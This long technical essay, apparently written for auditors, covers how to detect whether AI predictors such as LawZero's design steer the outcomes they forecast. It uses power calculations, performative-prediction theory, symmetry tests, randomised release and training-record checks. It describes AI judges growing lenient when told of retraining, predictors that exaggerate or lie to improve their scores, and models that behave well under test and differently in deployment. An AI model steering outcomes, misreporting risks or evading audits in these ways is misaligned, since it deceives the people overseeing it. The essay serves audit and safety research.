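Suppose the auditor wants to detect an average shift of 0.02, and the differences between the paired answers have a standard deviation of 0.10. With the usual 5 per cent two-sided significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of that size, the number of pairs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 / 0.02)² = 14² = 196.

The auditor therefore needs 392 questions to test one B outcome. Detecting a shift of 0.01 would take four times as many. If the auditor tests three outcomes and divides the 5 per cent among them to limit false alarms, each outcome needs about 262 pairs, or 786 pairs in total.

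The auditor should check the assumed standard deviation of 0.10 in a pilot by asking identical questions twice, because answers can vary widely between identical runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that an AI judge comparing the answers of two models changed 21.2 per cent of its verdicts on individual prompts when the test was rerun. The two models were about equally good, which probably made the verdicts less stable than usual. If all the variation in the predictor's answers is between reruns of the same question, asking each question four times and averaging would cut the number of pairs to 49. The auditor would still need 392 answers but could write far fewer questions.

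To pass the system, the auditor should require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the average shift to lie between −0.02 and 0.02. Failing to find a significant shift isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will usually find none. With 196 pairs, the interval extends about 0.014 either side of the average, so the average has to be within about 0.006 of zero. A predictor with no real shift would pass only about 60 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent takes about 325 pairs.

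### The nearest published trial

*Context Over Content* (2026) comes close to this design, although it tested AI judges that label other models' answers as safe or unsafe. It told the judges that their verdicts would have consequences, such as retraining, decommissioning or deployment. These consequences don't affect whether an answer is unsafe, so an honest judge should have ignored them.

All three judges became more lenient when told about retraining. DeepSeek-R1 labelled up to 7.1 percentage points fewer answers unsafe, and Qwen2.5-72B up to 6.0. This does not by itself show that the judges were trying to protect other models from retraining.

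The results for deployment make this doubtful. The experimenters expected the judges to be stricter when a lenient verdict could put a model into use, but all three again tended to be more lenient. DeepSeek-R1's largest drop, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, was under deployment. One explanation in the paper is that mentioning consequences of any kind makes the judges avoid conflict. If so, they resemble the second predictor in the table above. A version of the experiment with the effects reversed would have helped to show this.

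The trial does show that a few words about consequences can move an AI system's verdicts by several percentage points. A shift of 0.02 is therefore reasonable to look for, at least in ordinary language models. LawZero's predictor could behave quite differently.

### Effects in the question and effects in training

An auditor can run the test with pairs using only query access, because the question describes the effects. Staged access would let the auditor make the effects real, for example by running the renewal lottery with a willing customer. This could matter if the predictor can tell that a described effect is fictional. A later section discusses models that recognise tests.

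The pairs can detect only a predictor that changes its answer when it reads about an effect, so they would miss a fixed habit. Suppose a developer trained many versions of a predictor and kept the one that led to the most contract renewals. That version might understate every customer's risks without using any information about contracts. It would answer the rain questions without distortion, and it would understate the risk on the incident questions even when told that a high estimate would help the customer. It would therefore pass, even though the developer had selected it for its consequences. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the agent is the predictor together with the process that produced it.

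Only retraining can test that larger system for adaptation. The developer could train one predictor in a simulated market where customers renew after low risk estimates, and another where they renew after high ones, keeping the true risks, the starting weights and everything else the same. If renewals influence training, the first predictor should lean toward low estimates and the second toward high ones; otherwise, any difference should be due to chance. The auditor needs process access, including retraining on request, but can compare the finished predictors by querying them, without needing their weights.

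The sample size now depends on the number of training runs. Asking two predictors 10,000 questions each compares those two precisely, but they still count as only one pair. If the average lean in such pairs differs by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting a shift of 0.02 takes about ten pairs, or 20 training runs. No developer is likely to train its largest model 20 times for this test. Developers could afford to run it on small models, but a large model might respond to effects that a small one cannot learn about.

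The developer also has to generate new data in each simulated market. Kenton and colleagues show why with a recommender system designed to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. This was meant to remove its incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model is built from data on how people reacted to past recommendations, a change in those reactions will change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. If a developer reversed the effects of the system's outputs but reused the old data, the data wouldn't reflect the reversal, and the two predictors could be identical for that reason alone.

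For LawZero, the relevant data would include any records of what happened after earlier forecasts. Only later versions of the predictor can learn from those records, so retraining a single version might show no adaptation even if the predictors gradually adapted across versions.

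## Testing whether forecasts steer the outcomes they forecast

A forecast that a bank will fail can help make it fail, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. Publishing a forecast can therefore change whether it is right. A forecast of last year's rain can't affect its outcome, because the rain has already fallen.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines performative prediction as a situation where making a prediction can change reality, and adds that this can happen without anyone manipulating anything. Hudson (2025) gives everyday examples in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Inflation forecasts change what consumers do, crime forecasts change where the police go, and forecasts of death change who gets medical care.

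A predictor can take the effects of its forecasts into account without pursuing anything. It steers only if it chooses among possible forecasts by the outcomes they would bring about. Checking whether its forecasts come true is often not enough to tell whether it is steering.

### Several accurate answers to one question

Let f(p) be the probability of an event after a forecaster announces p. The announcement is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct once people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this as their standard of honesty. In their main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and its readers react according to

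f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces a 0.3 chance of a run, the actual chance is about 0.25, so the forecast is wrong. But announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the resulting chance. The AI could announce any of the three and be perfectly accurate, although a run is nine times as likely after an announcement of 0.9 as after one of 0.1.

At least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever f has no sudden jumps. There is exactly one if each extra percentage point in the announced forecast moves the real chance by less than a point. Hudson describes a hospital where no forecast is self-consistent. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the predictor forecasts 90 per cent, these patients get the care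 and 20 per cent die. If it forecasts 20 per cent, they don't get the care and 90 per cent die.

### Why a good score can reward steering

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, such as the log score (log loss with its sign reversed). Such a rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports its true beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. J. McCarthy stated that assumption in 1956, and most later work also makes it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

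Consider a charity appeal whose donors give more readily when they expect it to reach its target. Suppose that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 would each come true once announced. The expected log scores are

- for 0.5: 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69
- for 0.9: 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33.

A forecaster that maximises its score therefore announces 0.9, because its score improves when the outcome is easier to predict. The charity's welfare isn't part of the score, and announcing 0.1 would score just as well if that forecast would also come true.

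A score maximiser will usually exaggerate too. If it starts from a self-consistent forecast p and raises its announcement slightly, its expected log score changes at the rate f′(p) × ln(p/(1 − p)), where f′(p) is the strength of the readers' reaction. This rate is zero only if readers don't react or p is exactly one half. In the bank example, announcing about 0.97 gives the best expected score, and the chance of a run is then about 0.94. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the score-maximising forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with another proper rule, the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

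An auditor could catch a large exaggeration by checking calibration, but a predictor can sometimes steer without one. Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the real chance f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, so that the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. A predictor that announces 0.6 raises the real chance to 0.59, nine points above 0.5, while its forecast is off by only one point. The auditor would need about 19,000 independent forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that error.

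None of this shows that a predictor trained with a log score will become a score maximiser of this kind. Ordinary training adjusts a model to fit data that its forecasts didn't affect. Hudson lists four ways in which steering could still arise:

- The model searches for the forecast with the best expected score.
- Something other than the usual training updates selects among models, such as competition between companies.
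- A model trained only on historical data carries its habits into a setting where it can influence events.
- Developers find some other way to build powerful models.

### Who chooses between the accurate answers?

LawZero's design takes this choice away from the predictor. The scaffold asks what the probability of an event would be if it released a particular answer q, and repeats the question for different values of q. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a self-consistent answer as

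q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor, y is the statement, x is the context and "do" marks an action that the question takes as given. The predictor fills in the curve, and the scaffold picks a point on it by a rule that people can read.

The rule matters a great deal. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested that the choice could be blind to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits the least about the future. The July paper allows the scaffold to prefer the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, these rules give very different results:

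| Rule for choosing | Announcement | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected log score | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Self-consistent and least committal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Self-consistent and least harmful | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The least harmful rule seems clearly better for depositors, but it is a preference about outcomes. An auditor who sees only the released answers will correctly find that they steer away from bank runs, but may wrongly attribute the steering to the predictor. To avoid this error, the auditor should ask for the predictor's answers at several values of q and for the scaffold's rule.

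A second false alarm can come from repeated revision. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that results from publishing it, a forecast that starts at 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 drifts up to 0.9. Two such forecasters would differ only in where they started, even though they would appear to want opposite things.

When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold pick the one with the smallest gap between the announcement and the result. That would be a bad choice at Hudson's hospital, where the smallest gap is at exactly 70 per cent. That forecast is just low enough that the patients get no extra care, and 90 per cent of them die. A score maximiser would choose the same figure. The guardrail might not stop it, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and the patients might get no extra care in either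 case. It would be better to tell the hospital the risk both with and without the extra care.

### Remedies and what they leave open

Asking "what if you released q?" helps only if the answers are right, and Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the training data. They also forbid any training signal from passing back through the released forecast. But the Alignment Forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that oracles trained with a similar block may still optimise outcomes to find self-consistent forecasts.

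An older proposal is to score only the answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual Oracle", a question-answering AI that chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that part of the system occasionally triggers an "erasure event", in which the users don't see the answer. If the oracle is scored only on those unseen answers, it can't improve its score by manipulating readers.

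The answers then describe a world in which nobody has seen them. At the hospital, the oracle would predict that 90 per cent of the patients would die, they would get extra care, and only 20 per cent would die. The hospital needed that forecast, even though it would look badly wrong afterwards. Readers of a forecast about a bank or an election might instead want to know what will happen now that they have read it, which this oracle doesn't predict.

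Others have looked for scoring rules that remove the incentive. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages this in a model with audits. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues find rules that make the forecaster's best announcement arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. When several self-consistent forecasts exist, even the successful rules don't ensure that the forecaster picks a good one.

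Hudson studies a case closer to a guardrail. Someone is choosing between two projects and wants the one more likely to succeed. The forecaster knows their chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25. If it reports both honestly, the person picks the first project, and the forecaster expects a log score of −0.69. If it instead reports 0.2 for the first project, the person picks the second, and the forecaster expects −0.56. The person never tries the first project, so the lie goes undetected. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single forecaster if the person always picks the project with the better forecast.

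A guardrail that blocks actions based on predicted harm has the same weakness. A predictor scored on what happens next could improve its score by exaggerating the risk of any action whose results are hard to predict. The guardrail would block those actions, so its forecasts about them would never be tested.

Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each by its own score minus the other's. For each project, the person goes by the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster now dishonestly gives 0.2 for the first project and the other honestly gives 0.5, the person still picks the first project. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so the dishonest one expects to lose by about 0.22. Steering towards the more predictable project doesn't help either, because it would raise both scores equally. The proof assumes that both forecasters know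 the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can work, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

### Swapping equally likely futures

An auditor who can't see how the developer scored the predictor needs to look for steering in the finished product. LawZero's candidate for a property to look for is consequence-invariance. Its full definition has two parts:

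- *The shuffles.* A shuffle, σ, rearranges the possible histories of the world. It must be reversible, leave the past as it is, and preserve every probability under the prior P₀, so that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E.
- *The invariance.* A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such shuffle and every question that it accepts both before and after the shuffle. Here σy and σx are the statement and the context with the shuffled outcomes in place of the original ones.

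An exact Bayesian posterior always passes this test. If D is the training data, the probability it gives after a shuffle σ is P₀(σy, σx, D)/P₀(σx, D). The shuffle leaves D unchanged because D is in the past, and it preserves the prior, so this ratio equals P₀(y, x, D)/P₀(x, D), the probability before the shuffle.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The scaffold releases the predictor's probability that the next step will be to the right, and the marker's move depends on it. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 comes true, so if the predictor outputs 0.7, the marker moves right with probability 0.7.

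The relevant shuffle reverses left and right everywhere, including in the released forecasts. Let b(z) be the predictor's pull at position z, meaning its forecast of a step to the right minus one half. Invariance requires

b(−z) = −b(z).

A pull to the right at position 4 must come with an equal pull to the left at −4, and there can be no pull at 0.

Suppose a predictor forecasts 0.7 at every position below 3, 0.5 at 3 and 0.3 at every position above it. Outcomes occur at the forecast rates, so the predictor passes a calibration check. Yet in the long run, the marker spends about 87 per cent of its time within two steps of position 3. If the predictor always forecast 0.5, the marker's position after 1,000 steps would have a standard deviation of about 32.

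The symmetry rule catches this predictor:

| Position z | b(z) | b(−z) | Does b(−z) = −b(z)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

The breach appears only at positions from −3 to 3. An auditor who tested only positions further out would pass the predictor. A predictor that steered the marker towards 0 in the same way would pass at every position, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also note that the protection depends on how many suitable shuffles exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, but they analyse neither.

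The result also depends on the prior, because the mirror swap preserves probabilities only if the prior assigns equal probability to every forecast that the scaffold might release. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the scaffold releasing the forecasts that steer towards 3, a predictor that made those forecasts would match the posterior exactly and count as invariant. An auditor should therefore ask what probability the prior assigns to each forecast that might be released. Otherwise, the developer could defend any self-fulfilling pattern as something the predictor expected.

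### Building a fair swap

Bengio and colleagues don't offer consequence-invariance as a practical black-box test because a tester would have to demonstrate a true symmetry, and real events rarely have one. But an auditor can create symmetries with dice and coins, as long as they are rolled or flipped after the predictor has finished training.

The simplest test uses *coin-flip assignments*. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin for each of several hundred charity appeals. On heads, the developer gets a week of free computing if the appeal succeeds, and on tails, if it fails. The auditor tells the predictor, but not the donors, about the prize. The coin can't affect whether an appeal will succeed if donors see a forecast of 0.5, so it shouldn't affect the predictor's answers either. The predictor can influence the prize only by influencing the event it is forecasting, whereas in the earlier test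 with rain and contract renewals, the answer itself could win the prize.

*Relabelling the options* helps to rule out effects of wording. If donors are choosing between two projects, the auditor can flip a coin to choose which one the question calls "Option 1". If the predictor gives Option 1 a higher probability whichever project has that label, the label is biasing its forecasts, and the auditor should correct for this before looking for steering.

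*Randomised offsets* close the gap at the centre of the random walk. Bengio and colleagues bend the line into a ring of K positions and add a random offset after deployment, so that the marker is equally likely to start anywhere. An invariant predictor must then treat all positions alike, so it can't drive the marker towards any particular one. An auditor could have players move a counter round a board of 12 squares, guided by the forecasts they see. The auditor would rotate the numbering of the squares at random, and the predictor would fail if its forecasts' effect on the counter's movement differed from one numbered square to another. A predictor that always output 0.7 would pass, because it pushes the counter round the board without favouring any square, but it would fail the mirror swap.

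The auditor needs only query access to ask the questions and doesn't have to play the games to the end. A pass covers only the preferences that the auditor tied to a coin. A predictor that wanted charities to succeed but didn't care about free computing would pass the first test. Catching it would require a fair swap between success and failure, and no coin can make those two outcomes equivalent in a real appeal. The auditor should also average over many appeals and allow a tolerance for uneven errors.

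### Releasing answers at random

With staged access, the auditor can also measure how a forecast affects outcomes by showing it to a randomly chosen group, withholding it from the rest, and comparing what happens. A difference in outcomes isn't enough to show steering, since any useful warning changes what people do.

The auditor then has to compare the outcomes with the predictor's own estimates for each situation. Take 1,200 charity appeals of the kind described earlier, where forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 would each come true. The auditor randomly assigns 400 appeals to each of three groups. In this invented example, an honest predictor and a steering one expect the following success rates:

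| What donors see | Honest predictor expects | Steering predictor expects | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A forecast of 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| A forecast of 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The steering predictor produces only one false estimate, which is that 70 per cent of appeals would succeed if the scaffold released a forecast of 0.5. The scaffold therefore rejects 0.5 as inconsistent and releases 0.9. If the auditor compared only withheld forecasts with those the scaffold would normally release, every estimate checked would be accurate and the predictor would pass.

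The middle group provides the evidence of steering. With 400 appeals and a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor must therefore be able to choose which forecast people see, as well as whether they see one. In this example, both figures come true, so neither misleads the donors. Showing people a forecast the auditor expects to be false would be harder to justify.

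A predictor without a goal can still misjudge how donors react, because reactions are hard to predict. The auditor can repeat the experiment with the coin-flip prize from the earlier test. If the predictor exaggerates the chance of whichever outcome wins the prize, ordinary error is a poor explanation. If it makes the same mistake regardless of which outcome wins, it may misunderstand donors or have a preference unrelated to the prize.

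Several practical points affect the size and design of the trial:

- *Sample size.* To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect on an event with a probability near one half, the auditor needs about 1,570 cases in each of two groups. A ten-point effect takes about 390.
- *Leaks.* If donors to one appeal hear about the forecast for another, the groups are no longer separate. Randomising whole towns or websites reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent cases.
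- *The object under test.* The guardrail withholds some answers because it predicts harm. If the auditor counts those as randomly withheld, the two groups will differ before anyone reads anything.
- *Safety.* Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That isn't true of a storm warning, so some forecasts are unsuitable for the trial.

A trial like this can't cover a war or a national election, because each happens only once and nobody can release the forecast to only half the world. Steering may do the most damage in those cases. The auditor would have to rely on the predictor's behaviour in many small cases, and a predictor that steered only in large ones would wrongly pass.

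### What experiments have found so far

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether trained language models steer outcomes through their forecasts. Existing work on language-model forecasters mostly gives them no opportunity to do so. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on yes-or-no questions about news events, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. It found that five strictly proper scoring rules produced different forecasters, even though all five reward honest reports in theory. The events had already happened, so no forecast could change them. These models would be good subjects for a randomised release, because it would move them from historical data to events they can influence, which is Hudson's third route to steering.

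The closest experimental evidence comes from much smaller systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests a learner that repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero. Predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error on the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next round. Steering the outcome this way adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current round and removes the error due to the other number's variance on the next.

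Learners trained in the ordinary way, by gradually reducing their current error, passed the test. They could fail at high rates when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent. The scoring rule hadn't changed, but the selection step rewarded learners for how their earlier predictions had affected the later task. In a simulated news recommender, this kind of training also made users' interests drift earlier and faster. Moving learners between different copies of the environment prevented these failures in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

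Hudson deliberately trained small networks to steer. The networks predicted the results of eight possible actions, a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one, and the training rewarded the networks for influencing that choice. Their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all eight actions dropped sharply after an early improvement. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving earlier than with zero-sum training. An auditor who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would therefore have rated the steering networks higher.

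## Checking the training process instead of the trained model

An auditor who read the training code for Hudson's steering networks would see that it explicitly rewards them for influencing the decision. A developer could therefore make a claim about how it built its predictor, and the auditor could check that claim instead of testing the trained model.

LawZero's version of the claim is Requirement 3.36 in the July paper by Bengio and colleagues. Under it, nothing in the training objective, the updates to the network or the choice of checkpoint may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of its answers once deployed. A formal version applies the symmetry from the previous section to training. An auditor is better off with the plain version, because Bengio and colleagues say the formal one is hard to certify from behaviour and have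 not fully worked out how the two relate.

The requirement still lets a predictor learn about consequences. Training may penalise a wrong answer to the question "Would publishing this forecast cause a bank run?", but it must not penalise a forecast for causing a bank run.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) sets two conditions on training. First, the predictor must not have two-way interaction with the world during training, which rules out rewarding it when its live forecasts come true. Second, training must not optimise for *anticipated* effects either, because a model that can simulate the world could use simulation to find biased forecasts that would reduce its later errors.

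In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a *Science* article, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose regulating sufficiently capable agents by how developers build them, because testing them may be neither safe nor informative. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, while a test realistic enough to deceive the agent might let it do real damage. A genuine predictor would be much safer to test, but the auditor doesn't know at the start whether the system is one.

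### What to inspect

The auditor can turn the requirement into a list of things to check. Each check requires access to the training process, but not to the model's weights.

| Item | What the auditor looks for | Example of a breach or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sources | Every quantity that enters the loss or ranks outputs | A bonus when users like a forecast |
| Feedback from deployment | Data on what happened after the current predictor's answers went out | Nightly updates based on whether its public forecasts came true |
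| Selection rules | How the developer chose the checkpoint, the settings and the training run | Keeping the version that won the most contract renewals |
| Data | Where the records came from and who left any out | Dropping incident reports about customers |
| Training questions | How much weight training gives to questions about harm | So few that errors about harm cost almost nothing |
| Starting point | Random weights or an existing language model | Fine-tuning a chatbot that user ratings have shaped |

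Reward sources are the easiest item to check because they have to appear somewhere in the code. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the loss into a part that explains past data and a part that forecasts the future, and blocking the second from changing the beliefs learned through the first. An auditor can check for that block, although the researchers haven't shown that it satisfies the formal version of the requirement. If a learned component picks which tools to use, the auditor should also check that its training defines success as better prediction and not as an effect on the world.

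Deployment feedback is harder to check because LawZero lets later versions learn from what happened after earlier forecasts. This becomes a problem if the developer's staff also keep whatever training settings produced a popular first version. That preference wouldn't appear in the code, so the auditor would have to read meeting minutes and interview people.

The rule on selection excludes even selection for good consequences. A developer that discards a checkpoint because red-teamers expect it to cause harm appears to break the rule, though most of us would want the developer to discard it. The audit can also become a form of selection. If the developer retrains until a predictor passes, the auditor has helped choose a predictor that is good at passing. The audit report should therefore state how many candidates failed before one passed.

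An auditor needs to check the training data separately because the safety argument assumes that nobody chose the data to produce a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues treat attacks that select data this way as out of scope, so the theorem does not protect against them.

The most important thing to check may be whether training started from a pre-trained language model. Bengio and colleagues suspect that ordinary language models pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating people, and that training on human ratings makes this worse by rewarding effects on the raters. The predictor they specify therefore doesn't start from a pre-trained model. But they also see value in experiments that fine-tune one on contextualized data, as evidence of how the approach compares with others. The auditor of any LawZero prototype therefore has to ask whether it was built this way. If it was, another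 company may have done much of the training, and LawZero may not have the records.

A strict inspector will raise some false alarms. For example, if users' ratings slightly influenced how a predictor words its explanations, the training process would fail inspection even if the predictor's probabilities were not biased toward any outcome.

### How selection can undo a clean objective

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 why reading the objective isn't enough. They call an incentive *present* if acting on it would improve a learner's performance, *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it, and *revealed* if it would learn to. In their test with two random numbers, described in the previous section, a selection step revealed an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

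The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. If training counts only the current round, the learner should always defect. Learners without a selection step almost always passed. Adding population-based training, which copies the best learners over the worst, left the reward unchanged, but learners then often failed by giving up reward now to get more later. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

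One learner failed even though its training had no selection step, so an auditor who searched the code for a selection loop would have missed the problem. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The learner tended to repeat its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that its earlier cooperation had already made more rewarding, and it attributed the higher reward to its current move.

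The auditor could ask the developer to run its own training code on these two toy problems, including the step that picks the final model. This would take little compute and wouldn't involve the real predictor's weights. If the code cannot take in data affected by its own predictions, the test cannot run, which is a better result than a pass.

A pass is weak evidence because small learners may miss incentives that large ones find. In the simulated news recommender, population-based training increased the drift in users and their interests only among recommenders that were more than about 60 per cent accurate. Below that, it reduced the drift.

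### The safety theorem

Even if the inspection finds nothing, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the chance of this with a theorem:

P(the trained predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor is *dangerous* here if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. All possible predictors can be grouped into narrow bands by their training loss. If random initialisation alone picked the predictor, some share of each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make a band's dangerous share, in any band and at any step.

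Suppose R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million, however training moves predictors between the bands. If C_bad were a billion, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would rule nothing out. The proof takes only a few lines, so any reasonable dispute would be about whether the two numbers are small.

Bengio's talk uses Go to argue that predictors with difficult goals are rare. If about one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play follows a winning strategy with a probability of 10^−200. But Go programs win because their training rewards winning. In the theorem's terms, R_shell would be tiny and C_bad would be around 10^200. Rarity is therefore reassuring only if training lacks a signal that points towards the rare predictors, which Requirement 3.36 is meant to ensure.

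In the earlier mental-health chatbot example, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors was 10 to the power of −20,000, but only because the errors were independent. Suppose instead that one predictor in a million learns to treat a warm, reassuring tone as a sign that a reply is safe. That mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, in which case the share would be at least one in a million.

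In their appendix, Bengio and colleagues replace this illustration with an estimate based on how many *independent* deviations a harm requires. They acknowledge that the estimate can fail if the errors lie along directions that the training loss barely penalises. A shared cause, such as the reassuring tone, could reduce the number of independent deviations from 10,000 to one.

The starting point of training also matters, because R_shell describes predictors at initialisation. It would be very surprising if random weights encoded a plan for harming 100 people, but less surprising if the network had already been trained on many stories about manipulation.

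### Trying to prove the theorem's assumptions wrong

As an earlier section explained, sampling many predictors can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it.

If an auditor draws 3,000 predictors at random from a band and finds no dangerous ones, the true share could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor needs about three million predictors and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous one.

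Drawing low-loss networks at random is hard, since a network with random weights almost never has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that it keeps moving among networks instead of settling on one. A deliberate search by red-teamers is more likely to find a dangerous predictor than random sampling is, but finding one proves only that it exists, and refuting the claim requires finding many in the same loss band.

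They also suggest a check on C_bad. The developer compares predictors with about the same loss, some of which are dangerous on a stand-in for the real harm. It then tests whether it can identify the dangerous ones from quantities that steer the training, such as gradients. If it can, training might be concentrating on dangerous predictors by accident. To run this check, an auditor would need hosted inside access and many training runs, but not a copy of the weights.

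Somebody also has to choose the limit on harm. A stricter limit usually counts more predictors as dangerous, which may raise R_shell. A developer could get a more impressive probability by tolerating more harm, so the auditor should insist on setting the limit first.

### Could accurate prediction itself produce goals?

The main objection to certifying the training process is that goals may arise without any reward for consequences. To predict something difficult, such as the next decade of chemistry, a network might learn to plan its own reasoning, trying out approaches and keeping those that work. That planning process might come to pursue accuracy in the world at large. It could then favour forecasts that win it more computing power or make events easier to predict. If it behaved perfectly on the training data, its loss would be no different from an honest predictor's. Requirement 3.36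 restricts the training signal, not what the network learns, so it wouldn't exclude such a network.

One reply is that training changes networks gradually. An early, clumsy planner would sometimes distort a training answer to gain a later benefit. On a fixed dataset that benefit never arrives, so the distortion only reduces accuracy, and the updates weaken whatever caused it. This is a good reason to expect such planners to be rare, but it doesn't apply to one that never misbehaves until it can tell training from deployment.

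Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. To cause serious harm, an inner planner must either reveal itself in the readable explanations or make many coordinated errors in its risk estimates. Under the theorem, the resulting predictor counts as dangerous either way. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may contain beliefs it cannot express in words, and don't claim to have solved that problem.

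This reply seems to assume too quickly that the errors would show up in the loss.

Bengio and colleagues call the coordinated errors "high-loss" in one passage but say in another that a dangerous predictor has to keep its loss low. The second description is more worrying and probably more realistic. Suppose a predictor gives a 1 per cent risk where the honest answer is 30 per cent, on 10,000 questions out of a billion. Each error adds about 0.78 to the expected log loss on that question, but the average over all questions rises by less than 0.00001. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give non-negligible weight to questions about harm, which is why the inspection list includes the training questions.

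Like the reassuring tone, an inner planner would be a single cause of many errors, so the low probability of 10,000 separate mistakes is no evidence against it. Training records can't settle whether a finished network contains such a planner.

### Checking the records without the weights

A dishonest developer could hand over false records. To detect this, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give the auditor a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints saved during training. The auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly because hardware adds a little noise.

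If a developer forged 5 per cent of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who repeated 20 stretches chosen at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of including a forged one. If the developer forged only one, the chance would be 2 per cent.

Another check takes less computation and relies on networks fitting text unusually well just after training on it. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Choi and colleagues found that this effect was strongest at the next checkpoint. The auditor can compare how much the fit improved on the claimed training texts and on texts that the developer never used. If 10 per cent of the unused texts but only 3 per cent of the claimed texts fall below a given level of improvement, the developer can have skipped at most about 30 per cent of the claimed texts.

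The developer must also set the random starting weights and the data order by a method it can't rig. Otherwise it could invent a training history, for instance by claiming that training began at the finished weights.

These checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original training. But Choi and colleagues offer them as unproven heuristics, and say that any efficient method will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. A few thousand records of contract renewals could be such a change. The method also assumes that the auditor receives the data and the weights, so an outsider could use it only if the developer ran the checks on its own machines.

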